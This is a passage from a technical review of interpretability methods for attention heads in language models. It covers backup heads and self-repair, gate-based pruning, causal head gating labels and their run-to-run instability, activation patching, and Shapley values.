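Here w is a fixed change to the logits, such as a boost for the right name. The signal q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing. A second head, n, appears nowhere in the formula. In the intact model b and n both equal 1, and removing a head sets its output to 0. The proof compares the two heads:

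1. With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing either head changes nothing.
2. The derivative of the logits with respect to b is (1 − q) × w, which is zero. The derivative with respect to n is also zero.
3. The two heads also have the same output, so any score that uses only a head's output, derivative and removal effect must treat them alike.
4. With q = 0, the bracket equals b. Removing the backup now loses w, while removing n still changes nothing.

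No amount of text would help a removal or gradient score in this situation. But the proof covers only a perfectly dormant backup and information about one head at a time. Real backups are partly active, and relations between heads can reveal them too. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output strength tracked that of the name movers. This found the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did, without removing any heads.

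### How well the method finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that aren't name movers and checked where the eight known backups ranked. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every backup ranks above every non-backup.

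| Effect measured by | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the head | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Gradient | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Gradient corrected for cancelling effects | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

The top right figure is conditional co-ablation. The gradient in the second row is calculated like Michel and colleagues' score, but for the margin instead of the loss. All three methods work well when they use the difference between the two states, so that comparison matters more than how one measures a head's effect.

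Despite conditional co-ablation's AUC of 0.941, only four of its top eight heads and about six of its top 20 were known backups. Some of the others may be real backups that Wang and colleagues missed. Replacing head outputs with averages instead of zeros raised the AUC from 0.603 to 0.753 for single removal and from 0.941 to 0.974 for conditional co-ablation, so part of the apparent failure of single-head scores comes from zero ablation.

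Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three important heads would make the backups stand out. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the method is detecting something specific to the name movers.

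Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads produce the recovery. They removed the name movers and fixed the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they fixed the eight known backups and 0.27 when they fixed random heads, although the random result varied a lot.

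The large advantage on the name task may not be typical, because evidence from other settings is weaker. Across 12 combinations of prompt type and primary set in GPT-2 small, the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with each head's measured share of the recovery. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models on repeating random tokens. They removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by each method, expecting better choices to do more damage. On average, heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 6.7 times as much damage as random heads, compared with 6.9 times for the corrected gradient, which uses only the intact model, and 4.2 times for single removal. Single removal did better than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models.

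### Someone has to supply the primary set

Conditional co-ablation needs a primary set to start from, and Gong and colleagues leave finding one to other methods. This is a serious gap for anyone working only from next-token loss. In the example with two interchangeable heads, A and B both score zero, so a researcher has no reason to put either in the primary set.

For the name task, Gong and colleagues used a different method and recovered exactly the three name movers by looking for heads that attend to the right name, copy it and contribute most to its logit. This method requires knowing the right answer and roughly how the model computes it, which a researcher relying on next-token loss usually doesn't know.

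A researcher could still try the highest-ranked heads from an ordinary ranking as the primary set. The method works well even when the set is incomplete, since one name mover alone gave an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A ranking based on next-token loss would probably include many heads that have little to do with the capability, so it seems best to start with only a few of the top heads.

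### Compensation as a fixed opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components respond to the strength of a signal in the same way whether or not the model is intact. In their account, removing the source of the signal reveals this existing response rather than switching on a new one.

A single removal can't test this because it gives only one point on a curve. Ahmad and colleagues instead vary the signal in steps, using pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let a be a component's activation on the current prompt and m the average of its activations on the pair. Setting the activation to v gives a dose of

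λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the model intact. At 0 the component no longer distinguishes the two prompts, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite prompt. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint m is 3. Setting the neuron to zero then gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal. On the false statement the dose is +1.5, so zeroing the neuron strengthens the signal. If the activations were 5 and 4, the dose on the true statement would be −9.

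Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later components respond. They defined a component's contribution as the fall in the right answer's lead when they replaced its activation with the value from the opposite prompt. Between doses of −1 and 1, most contributions followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to it. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, because it contributes less as the signal gets stronger. A component with positive γ is a relay that passes the signal on.

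A counterweight whose own contribution is 0.1 and whose γ is −0.4 contributes −0.3 in the intact model, 0.1 at a dose of 0 and 0.5 at a dose of −1. Someone who saw only the first and last values might think the component's role had reversed, although the same rule gives all three values.

### Evidence for the straight line

The main test used true-or-false questions in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues varied the one or two MLP neurons that carried slightly over half of the effect on the answer. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

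The weights also partly predicted the slopes. Components whose input weights lined up with what the varied neurons write tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the idea that the response is a permanent feature of the model.

The most relevant evidence for attention heads comes from the name task in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues varied the two name movers in layer 9 and examined the ten heads of the known circuit in layers 10 and 11. Seven responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the change. The strongest was L10H7, the copy-suppressing head, with a slope of −0.89, while the next strongest had a slope of −0.13.

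Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled L10H7, apparently because much of the signal had been reaching it through L10H7.

There are several reasons not to extend this account to all self-repair yet:

- The main test covers one task at one answer position. Most of the 81 components are single MLP neurons, and nearly all the others are small parts of heads.
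- Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere.
- The test doses lie between those used for fitting. They show that the response is smooth, but other smooth curves might fit too.
- Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off. Averaging either of the two name movers can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, and did so for 40% of prompt pairs in one case and 8% in the other.
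- The result for heads depends somewhat on the analysis. Without the intact model's data point, two of the heads in layers 10 and 11 no longer passed the test, and one head that the signal couldn't reach did pass. Under another way of choosing the reference values, all ten passed.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, well below Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%. But the interventions differ, since removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, while swapping in an activation from a matched prompt doesn't necessarily do so.

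### Where the two accounts agree

Both accounts imply that single-head scores understate the importance of heads whose loss other components offset. They also agree that the response is gradual. Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps and measured how much removing a backup head then lowered the margin:

| Reduction in the name movers' output | Average effect of removing one backup head |
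|---|---|
| None | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

This is almost exactly a straight line, as Ahmad and colleagues' account predicts. Even the perfectly dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof follows a straight line, because its contribution is (1 − q) × w, which rises steadily if q falls gradually from 1 to 0.

Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. A head with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the intact model. For example, a head with a contribution of 0.14 − 0.07λ adds 0.07 in the intact model (λ = 1) and 0.21 at a dose of −1. Gong and colleagues could correctly call it a weak backup that becomes stronger, and Ahmad and colleagues could correctly call it a counterweight.

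The two studies seem to differ about one head, L10H6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. In Ahmad and colleagues' main analysis, it was one of the two heads that barely responded. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and measured what the head wrote directly to the output, while Ahmad and colleagues varied two name movers and measured the head's total effect.

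### What would separate them

The accounts make different predictions if some backups switch on. A backup that switches on would contribute the same amount until the signal fell below a certain level, then contribute more. Under a fixed opposition, its contribution would change with the first small reduction in the signal.

Averages can hide this difference. If a head switches on abruptly but at a different level on each prompt, and those levels are spread evenly, its average contribution rises in a straight line. Averaging over several heads can have the same effect. The published results are averages over many prompts, and Gong and colleagues also average over eight heads, so the results don't rule out abrupt switches.

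A better test would use the same primary set and the same measure for both accounts, vary the signal in small steps near the intact state, and examine each head on each prompt separately. Researchers could also look for the opposition without intervening. If it is always present, then among otherwise similar prompts, backup heads should contribute less on those where the name movers write more strongly.

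## Fitting gates to all heads at once

Scoring heads one at a time fails when two heads can each do the same job, because removing either one alone doesn't change the loss. One remedy is to give every head a gate and adjust all the gates together, so that the effect of closing one gate depends on which others are open.

Take two interchangeable heads again, with a loss of 0.5 if at least one is present and 2.5 if neither is. Suppose that the fit also adds a penalty of 0.1 for each open gate:

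| Open gates | Loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Keeping one head and closing the other gives the lowest total. But keeping A gives the same total as keeping B, so chance details of the fit determine which head stays.

A model with 1,024 heads has 2^1024 possible on/off settings, far too many to try. Gradient descent doesn't need to try them all because one backward pass gives the slope of the loss for every gate. Each step recalculates the slopes at the new setting, so the method can account for interactions between heads without testing pairs or triples, though it may not find the best setting.

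### Gates for pruning a translation model

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used such gates to prune translation models. They wanted to penalise the number of open gates, but a count jumps from one whole number to the next and so has no useful slope. They therefore made each gate random during fitting:

1. Draw a number between 0 and 1 from a smooth distribution whose shape depends on an adjustable parameter.
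2. Stretch the range slightly at both ends, for instance to run from −0.1 to 1.1.
3. Set anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1.

A gate can now be exactly zero, yet the probability of this changes smoothly with the parameter. The fit minimises

objective = translation loss + λ × Σ_h P(gate h is not zero)

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and λ is the penalty for each, so a higher λ leaves fewer heads. Nearly all gates ended up either fully open or fully closed, which Voita and colleagues attribute to the random noise.

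The encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence, had 48 heads. On English–Russian news data, removing 38 of them lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, by only 0.15 from about 29.6. On film subtitles, the model stayed within 0.25 BLEU of its full score with four encoder heads. Heads with a recognisable function, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject, were removed last.

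Voita and colleagues trained the encoder's weights along with the gates, so these results don't show which heads the original model relied on. As the number of heads fell, some functions moved to other heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track syntax as well. An engineer would welcome this, but a surviving head may be performing a function it took on during pruning.

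### Gates on a frozen model

Freezing the weights removes this problem. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) does this with GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. The gates are either on or off in the forward pass, but the backward pass treats them as smooth so that they have gradients. The objective penalises any rise in next-token loss above the intact model's and adds a small penalty for each gate that is on.

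They fitted the gates on one part of WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on another. They also counted how many memorised passages the model could still reproduce, by giving it 32 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 32 exactly.

| GPT-2 XL | Heads left | Perplexity | Passages recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| Closed by the fit | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
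| Closed at random | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |

The fit found 729 heads that could be removed together without raising the loss on this kind of text, while removing 729 random heads ruined the model. Comparing the fit with the 729 heads with the lowest single-head scores would have better tested whether joint fitting helps.

Fitting 1,200 switches to Wikipedia articles is a form of training on those articles, so some improvement on similar articles is unsurprising. The lower perplexity therefore doesn't show that the closed heads were harmful in general. The model also lost 91.5% of its ability to recite, which the loss used for fitting didn't reveal. People may be glad to lose this ability, but a useful one could disappear in the same way.

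The remaining heads also behaved differently once the others were removed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's averages included the removed heads, so they couldn't show whether the remaining ones spread their attention more widely. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro average over active heads only, and report that attention entropy on memorised text rose from 1.27 to 3.53 per head. Removing low-entropy heads could explain some of this rise, but not all of it. The 471 remaining heads had a total entropy of 1,664, more than the 1,528 of all 1,200 heads in the intact model. Since entropy can't be negative, those 471 heads had a total of at most 1,528 before the removal, so their average must have risen by at least 0.29.

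### Causal head gating, step by step

Nam and colleagues also freeze the weights, but they fit the gates more than once to separate heads that help from heads that make no difference. A gate multiplies a head's output after the head has gathered information from earlier tokens and before the output matrix W_O:

gated output at position i = g × (Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_V) · W_O

Unlike a closed gate in DuoAttention, a closed gate here sets the head's output to zero.

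The position of the gate can change which heads appear to matter. Most code joins the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, so each number in the result mixes contributions from all heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing. In GPT-2 small, the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from zeroing the slice before mixing, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

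Each gate g is calculated from an adjustable number z, its logit, as g = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The objective is

objective = −Σ log P(target text | prompt, gates) − λ × Σ_h clip(z_h)

The first term is next-token loss on the target text, such as a worked solution, without the prompt. The second term gently pushes every gate in one direction, which in this version is towards 1 if λ is positive and towards 0 if λ is negative. Clipping stops the push once z passes a set limit, so the push can't grow enough to overwhelm the loss.

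The procedure has three fits:

1. Fit the gates with λ = 0, so that only the loss moves them.
2. Starting from the result, fit again with a positive λ. Call these gates G⁺.
3. Starting from the same result, fit again with a negative λ. Call these gates G⁻.

The first fit alone would be hard to interpret. If a head has no effect on the loss, nothing moves its gate, so the gate may end near 1 only because it started there. One later fit pushes such a gate up and the other pushes it down, while a gate that affects the loss should stay where it is. Both later fits start from the same point, so differences between G⁺ and G⁻ come from the push.

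In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, a later application of the method, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) clip z at −4 and 4, which correspond to gates of 0.02 and 0.98, and set λ to 0.1 in either direction. An example in the documentation for the method's code package, *Causal Head Gating (CHG)* on PyPI, uses a weight of 0.15 and 500 updates with and without the push.

The sign of λ is easy to get wrong. In the package, the positive stage pushes gates towards 0, the opposite of the original paper's convention. Ren and colleagues describe their fits using the package's convention, but their printed formula pushes gates towards 1. Anyone using the method can check the direction by seeing which of the two fits ends with fewer open gates.

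### From two gate values to a label

Each head now has two gate values, from which Nam and colleagues calculate three scores:

- facilitating = G⁻
- interfering = 1 − G⁺
- irrelevant = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

A facilitating head keeps its gate open even when the fit pushes it shut. An interfering head's gate stays shut even when the fit pushes it open. The gate of an irrelevant head goes whichever way the fit pushes it. Some invented values show how the scores work:

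| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitating | Interfering | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hurts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Makes no difference | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Moves against the push | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The formula for irrelevance comes from the paper's table. The running text reverses it to G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), which would give a score of almost zero to the third head and a high score to the fourth, whose gate moves against the push both times. Nam and colleagues say that such contradictions are rare and may reflect more complicated interactions between heads.

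The package documentation swaps two labels, applying "interfering" to heads with a high G⁺ and a low G⁻, and "irrelevant" to heads with low values of both. Ren and colleagues use these swapped labels, so their "interfering" heads are the ones Nam and colleagues call irrelevant.

When two heads are interchangeable, the upward push should leave both gates open. If the downward push closes one gate, the head whose gate stays open gets the label "facilitating" and the other gets "irrelevant", although they do the same job.

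### How small an effect keeps a gate open

The settings of Ren and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much a head must help to count as facilitating. Suppose that closing a gate raises the mean loss by s nats, in a straight line from g = 1 to g = 0. A small change in z changes g by g(1 − g) times as much, so the loss pulls z upwards with a strength of s × g(1 − g). Their objective averages the second term over all N heads, so the push downwards has a strength of λ/N. The gate settles where the two are equal:

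s × g × (1 − g) = λ / N

Since g(1 − g) is never more than 1/4, no balance is possible if s is below 4λ/N, and the gate closes. With λ = 0.1 and the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, this threshold is about 0.0004 nats per scored token. A gate that starts open ends up as follows:

| Rise in mean loss if the head is missing | Value of G⁻ |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 0.0005 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.006 | at least 0.98 |
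| 2.0 | at least 0.98 |

So the gates sort heads into kinds but barely rank them by importance. A head that lowers the loss by 0.006 nats gets about the same score as one that lowers it by 2. In the earlier passage of 1,000 tokens, removing the retrieval heads raised the loss by 0.012 nats, and removing the head that tracked style raised it by 0.02. All of their gates could stay open, which would keep the retrieval heads but not distinguish them from the style head.

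A threshold this low would help explain why Nam and colleagues describe their method as better at catching relevant heads than at excluding irrelevant ones. The actual threshold in a given fit may be higher or lower, because fitting stops after a fixed number of noisy steps and the objective in the original paper uses sums instead of averages.

### Results in four Llama models

Nam and colleagues tested the method on four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, one of them trained to follow instructions. They used worked maths solutions from OpenMathInstruct-2, syntax problems from BIG-Bench and questions from CommonsenseQA. They repeated the fits with ten random seeds for each model and dataset.

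| Dataset | Heads with a facilitating score of at least 0.5 | Heads with an irrelevant score of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Maths | 52.6% | 39.0% |

These are overall shares, and the label of an individual head often changes from one seed to the next.

Nam and colleagues suggest that maths needs more heads because it is more complex. Part of the difference may come from the text being scored. A worked solution contains English, formulas and arithmetic over many tokens, so a head can lower the loss slightly in many ways, and that may be enough to keep its gate open. An answer to a commonsense question is much shorter and less varied. Scoring only the final answers to the maths problems would help tell these explanations apart.

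The pattern was very similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.992 between their scores. The models have different numbers of heads, so the correlation can't match each head with a counterpart and presumably compares the overall distributions. Two distributions with many scores near 0 and many near 1 will correlate strongly even if the heads do quite different things, so the high correlation is less impressive than it sounds.

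### What the ablation check can show

To test the labels, Nam and colleagues started from the model with the G⁺ gates in place. They sorted the heads by one of the three scores and went down the list, comparing the log-probability of the target text with those heads' gates set to 0 and set to 1. Closing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, closing irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and closing interfering heads raised it until no interfering heads were left.

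The fitting procedure should produce roughly this result anyway. A gate stays open against the downward push because closing it raises the loss, and the check measures that rise. The check could still have failed if the fit had been poor or the gates had interacted strongly, because the fit follows local slopes while the check moves gates all the way and closes up to 50 together. Passing is therefore good evidence that the scores describe how the gates affect this loss.

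Passing the check isn't evidence that the heads serve the capability. Suppose 60 of the 200 tokens in a solution are LaTeX commands. One head makes each command easier to predict by 0.05 nats, and another makes two crucial digits easier by 1 nat each. Closing the first head's gate raises the mean loss by 0.015 nats, and closing the second's raises it by 0.010. Both heads count as facilitating and pass the check, but only the second does arithmetic. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate such components, and offer a contrastive version that fits the gates to keep one form of a task while losing another.

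The check also gives little information about the intact model, since the G⁺ gates have already closed the interfering heads. The description of the check doesn't mention held-out text, so some of the agreement could come from peculiarities of the examples used for fitting. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) guards against this when looking for heads that make a model repeat the wrong name. It selects harmful heads on one set of prompts, keeps that list fixed, and then tests those heads on prompts with other names and sentence templates.

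Huang used held-out examples and random controls to test single-head ablations in GPT-2 small. Using half the examples of a copying task, Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most damage. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the answer by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 nats for random heads. This effect was clearly real, but it may not have been specific to copying. It was 0.14 nats larger on copying than on arithmetic, but random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference 8% of the time, and the difference fell to 0.06 nats in a larger run. Huang did find a specific effect in a smaller model, DistilGPT2. Testing on held-out text can therefore rule out overfitting without showing that a head serves only one capability.

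Accuracy gives a more independent test of the labels, and the results of Ren and colleagues are less encouraging. They fitted gates to Llama 3.1 8B using questions that it answered correctly and confidently, with the model's own answers as the target text. They then removed heads completely and measured accuracy on MMLU:

| Heads removed, by the original paper's labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
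| Irrelevant | 43% |
| Irrelevant and interfering | 24% |

The model that kept only its facilitating heads did no better than guessing among four options. If the labels held for accuracy, removing the irrelevant heads would have changed little, and also removing the interfering ones would have helped. Ren and colleagues typically fitted the gates on fewer than 50 examples, so overfitting is a likely cause. They also rounded the gradual gates to on or off at a threshold of 0.5, which could have removed many heads that each helped a little. The result doesn't refute the labels that Nam and colleagues obtained from larger datasets, but it shows that labels that pass a check based on loss still need to be tested on accuracy.

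### Comparison with activation patching

Nam and colleagues also compared their scores with activation patching, which doesn't rely on the loss used to fit the gates. This method copies a head's output from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one and measures how much the answer changes.

The comparison used the instruction-following Llama model with three billion parameters and two groups of tasks. One group had six function-vector tasks, such as giving antonyms or naming capitals, with ten examples in each prompt. The corrupted prompts had shuffled answers, as in Todd and colleagues' method. A head counted as important if its patching score was more than three standard deviations above the mean.

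The other group tested symbolic rules. In an ABA pattern the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. Earlier work had found three kinds of head that handle these rules. The first kind converts words into abstract symbols, the second predicts the next symbol, and the third turns that symbol back into a word. Researchers find each kind by patching between prompts that differ only in the rule or only in the words.

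*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds two useful controls to patching on symbolic rules. One copies activations from a prompt with the same rule but different words, so any effect that remains can't depend on the particular words. The other patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. The result counts as evidence for the circuit only if patching from the matched prompt has a larger effect than both controls.

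Heads that patching found important had much higher facilitating scores than other heads (p < 10⁻⁸ for the function-vector tasks and p < 10⁻¹⁵ for the symbolic ones). But each head's score was its maximum over ten fits for each function-vector task and 20 for each symbolic task. Nam and colleagues chose the maximum because a head may belong to one sufficient set and not another, so it can look irrelevant in some fits.

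Taking the maximum raises the scores of both groups, so it doesn't create the difference between them, but it does make a high score easy to get. On the syntax, commonsense and maths data, 68% to 74% of this model's heads had a facilitating score of at least 0.5 in at least one of ten fits. If the function-vector tasks are similar, a head chosen at random would probably reach 0.5 too.

The agreement therefore supports the claim that gating finds relevant heads, but it is little evidence of how many irrelevant ones gating also selects. For the function-vector tasks, patching with a threshold of three standard deviations above the mean can confirm at most a tenth of heads, because no more than a tenth of any set of numbers can be that far above its mean. If 70% of heads reach a high facilitating score in at least one fit, at least six-sevenths of those heads must remain unconfirmed.

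Not all of the unconfirmed heads would be false positives. A head that reads the question-and-answer format may be necessary for the task, but patching won't detect it if both prompts have the same format. Patching one head at a time can also miss heads with backups, and three standard deviations is an arbitrary cut-off. To estimate the number of false positives, a researcher would have to test the unconfirmed heads directly, for instance by removing them and measuring accuracy on this task and on others.

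Joint fitting can also be used to choose which heads to patch. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) fits a mask that selects 32 heads as a group, then compares patching them with patching random heads from the same layers. It fits a separate mask for each direction of patching. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two masks shared 16 heads, whereas two random sets of 32 from all 1,024 heads would share about one.

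## Reading gates that differ from run to run

When two heads are interchangeable, chance decides which one a gate fit keeps, so the same procedure can select different heads from run to run. Nam and colleagues fitted gates ten times for each model and dataset, and most heads changed label at least once across the runs. Before using such results, a researcher has to decide how to combine the runs and work out whether they differ because of noise or because of how the model works.

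### Ten fits of the same two heads

In the earlier example, the loss is 0.5 if at least one of heads A and B is present and 2.5 if neither is. An upward push leaves both gates open, and a downward push closes one of them. The formula given earlier for partly open gates shows that the further A's gate closes, the more closing B's raises the loss. If B's gate is slightly more open than A's, the loss pulls B's up slightly harder, and the gap widens until A's is shut and B's is open. Small initial differences come from the seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the examples.

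Suppose ten downward fits keep head A six times and head B four times. The table summarises G⁻, the gate value after a downward push, for these heads and two others. Head C has no substitute, and head D does nothing, but its gate stays open once by accident.

| Head | Fits that keep it | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| B | 4 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
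| C | 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| D | 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The minimum is high only for heads that every fit kept. Selecting heads by the minimum would keep C but lose the job that A and B share. The maximum is high for all the heads that matter, but also for D. The maximum also gets less selective with every extra run. If a useless gate has a one in ten chance of staying open in each fit, 65% of useless gates will be open at least once in ten fits, and 88% in twenty.

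The mean shows how often a head stayed open across the fits, not how important it is. A and B are equally useful, and the difference between 0.60 and 0.40 is luck. Ten tosses of a fair coin split unevenly about three times in four. Averaging can also lose a whole function. If three interchangeable heads each stay open in a third of the fits, each has a mean of about 0.34, and a cut-off of 0.5 would remove all three. An engineer who wants a smaller model is usually better off taking all the gates from one fit, because that combination at least worked together.

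Ten fits are too few to identify substitutes by looking for pairs of heads in which exactly one gate is open in every fit. If every gate opened or closed at random with equal probability, a given pair would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing this pattern. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, so about 500 would look like substitutes by chance. Twenty fits would bring the expected number below one, but checking a suspected pair would still require removing both heads together.

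### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a game, doesn't depend on a seed. To apply it here, imagine starting with no heads and adding them one at a time in a random order. A head's Shapley value is the amount by which it lowers the loss when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders. For n heads this is

Shapley value of h = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (loss with S − loss with S and h)

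where S runs over all subsets of the other heads and |S| is the number of heads in S.

In the example, A is added before B half the time and lowers the loss by 2.0. Otherwise B is already present and adding A changes nothing. A's Shapley value is therefore 1.0, and so is B's. The two values add up to the full 2.0 that the pair contributes. By contrast, removing one head at a time gives both a score of zero, and a single gate fit gives all the credit to one of them.

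But a Shapley value doesn't show how two heads work together:

| How the two heads work | Rise in loss from removing one | Gates after a downward push | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | One open, and which one varies | 1.0 |
| Each lowers the loss by 1.0 | 1.0 | Both open | 1.0 |
| The model needs both | 2.0 | Both open | 1.0 |

The removal score distinguishes all three cases, so it's worth computing alongside the Shapley value.

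An exact calculation needs the loss for every subset of heads, which is impossible for 1,024 heads but feasible for a short list. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 MLP neurons, which is enough to compute exact values. Twenty heads would need about a million subsets. For a whole model, a researcher has to sample random orderings of the heads. Half of the average then comes from models missing at least half of their heads, which may produce nonsense with or without one more head.

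### How much the labels vary in practice

Using the same cut-off of 0.5, Nam and colleagues found that 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one seed. The table compares the overall shares of facilitating heads, given earlier, with the shares that were facilitating in at least one fit and in every fit. Each entry is a range over the four Llama models.

| Dataset | Overall share | In at least one of ten fits | In all ten fits |
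|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 67.9% to 72.8% | 0.7% to 1.5% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 56.6% to 75.4% | 3.0% to 18.7% |
| Maths | 52.6% | 74.4% to 81.1% | 18.3% to 38.3% |

Fewer than 5% of heads were always facilitating in seven of the eight pairings of a model with a task (syntax or commonsense). The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions, at 18.7%. At most 1.3% of heads were always interfering on any dataset.

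If each head had a fixed label, all three columns would be equal. If each fit assigned labels at random in the overall proportions, about 95% of heads would be facilitating at least once on syntax, and practically none would be facilitating every time. The syntax results are closer to the random case. On maths, random labels would make 99.9% of heads facilitating at least once and 0.2% facilitating every time, but the actual results are much more stable. The share of heads that are facilitating every time is about half the overall facilitating share on maths, but only about a twentieth on syntax.

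Some heads received opposite labels in different fits. In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating on syntax in at least one fit and 57.2% were interfering in at least one. The two shares total 129.3%, so at least 29.3% of heads received both labels. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. For example, a head that suppresses copying might help while the copying heads are active and hurt once the fit has turned them off.

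Noise is another possible explanation. A gate whose effect on the loss is close to the threshold for staying open could end up either open or closed. A short answer to a syntax question also gives the fit fewer tokens to learn from than a worked maths solution does.

A researcher can tell the two explanations apart by keeping only the heads that both fits kept and measuring the loss again. The loss should stay close to that of either full set if the fits differ only in useless heads, but it will rise if they kept different heads that can substitute for each other. In the example, {A} and {B} have no heads in common, so the loss returns to 2.5.

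### Why so many sets can work

A little duplication among heads allows many different sets to do the same task. Suppose a task consists of ten jobs, and either of two interchangeable heads can do each job. Then 2^10 = 1,024 different sets of ten heads can do the whole task. Two of these sets chosen at random share five heads on average and contain 15 between them, so their overlap (shared heads divided by heads in either set) is about 33%.

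After ten fits, probably no head will appear in every set, because the chance that the same head did a given job all ten times is one in 512. A researcher might conclude that the model has no stable mechanism, even though the list of ten pairs would describe the mechanism completely.

Many sets of components can also work without any duplication if the measure has a cut-off. Suppose that 12 components each add 1 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and that the model answers correctly if at least four are present. Any four are enough, so there are 495 smallest sets, and the 12 components can be divided into three of them with no overlap. If the model needs ten of the 12, there are 66 smallest sets, and any two share at least eight components.

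Yavuz found something like this in three models with one to two billion parameters. Each question took two steps. One, for example, went from The Lion King to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the final one, such as "Simba" to "Scar".

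Often some of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer. Among the questions where all 12 changed it, two non-overlapping groups could each do so on 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. But the neurons mostly weren't copies of each other. Their effects built up gradually, and a scaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets.

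The cut-off also explains why separate groups were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the lead was below 4 logits, and for 4 of 13 where it was larger. A smaller lead takes fewer neurons to overturn, so more are left to form a second group. Yavuz chose the limit of 4 after seeing results from one model, so this pattern needs testing on new questions.

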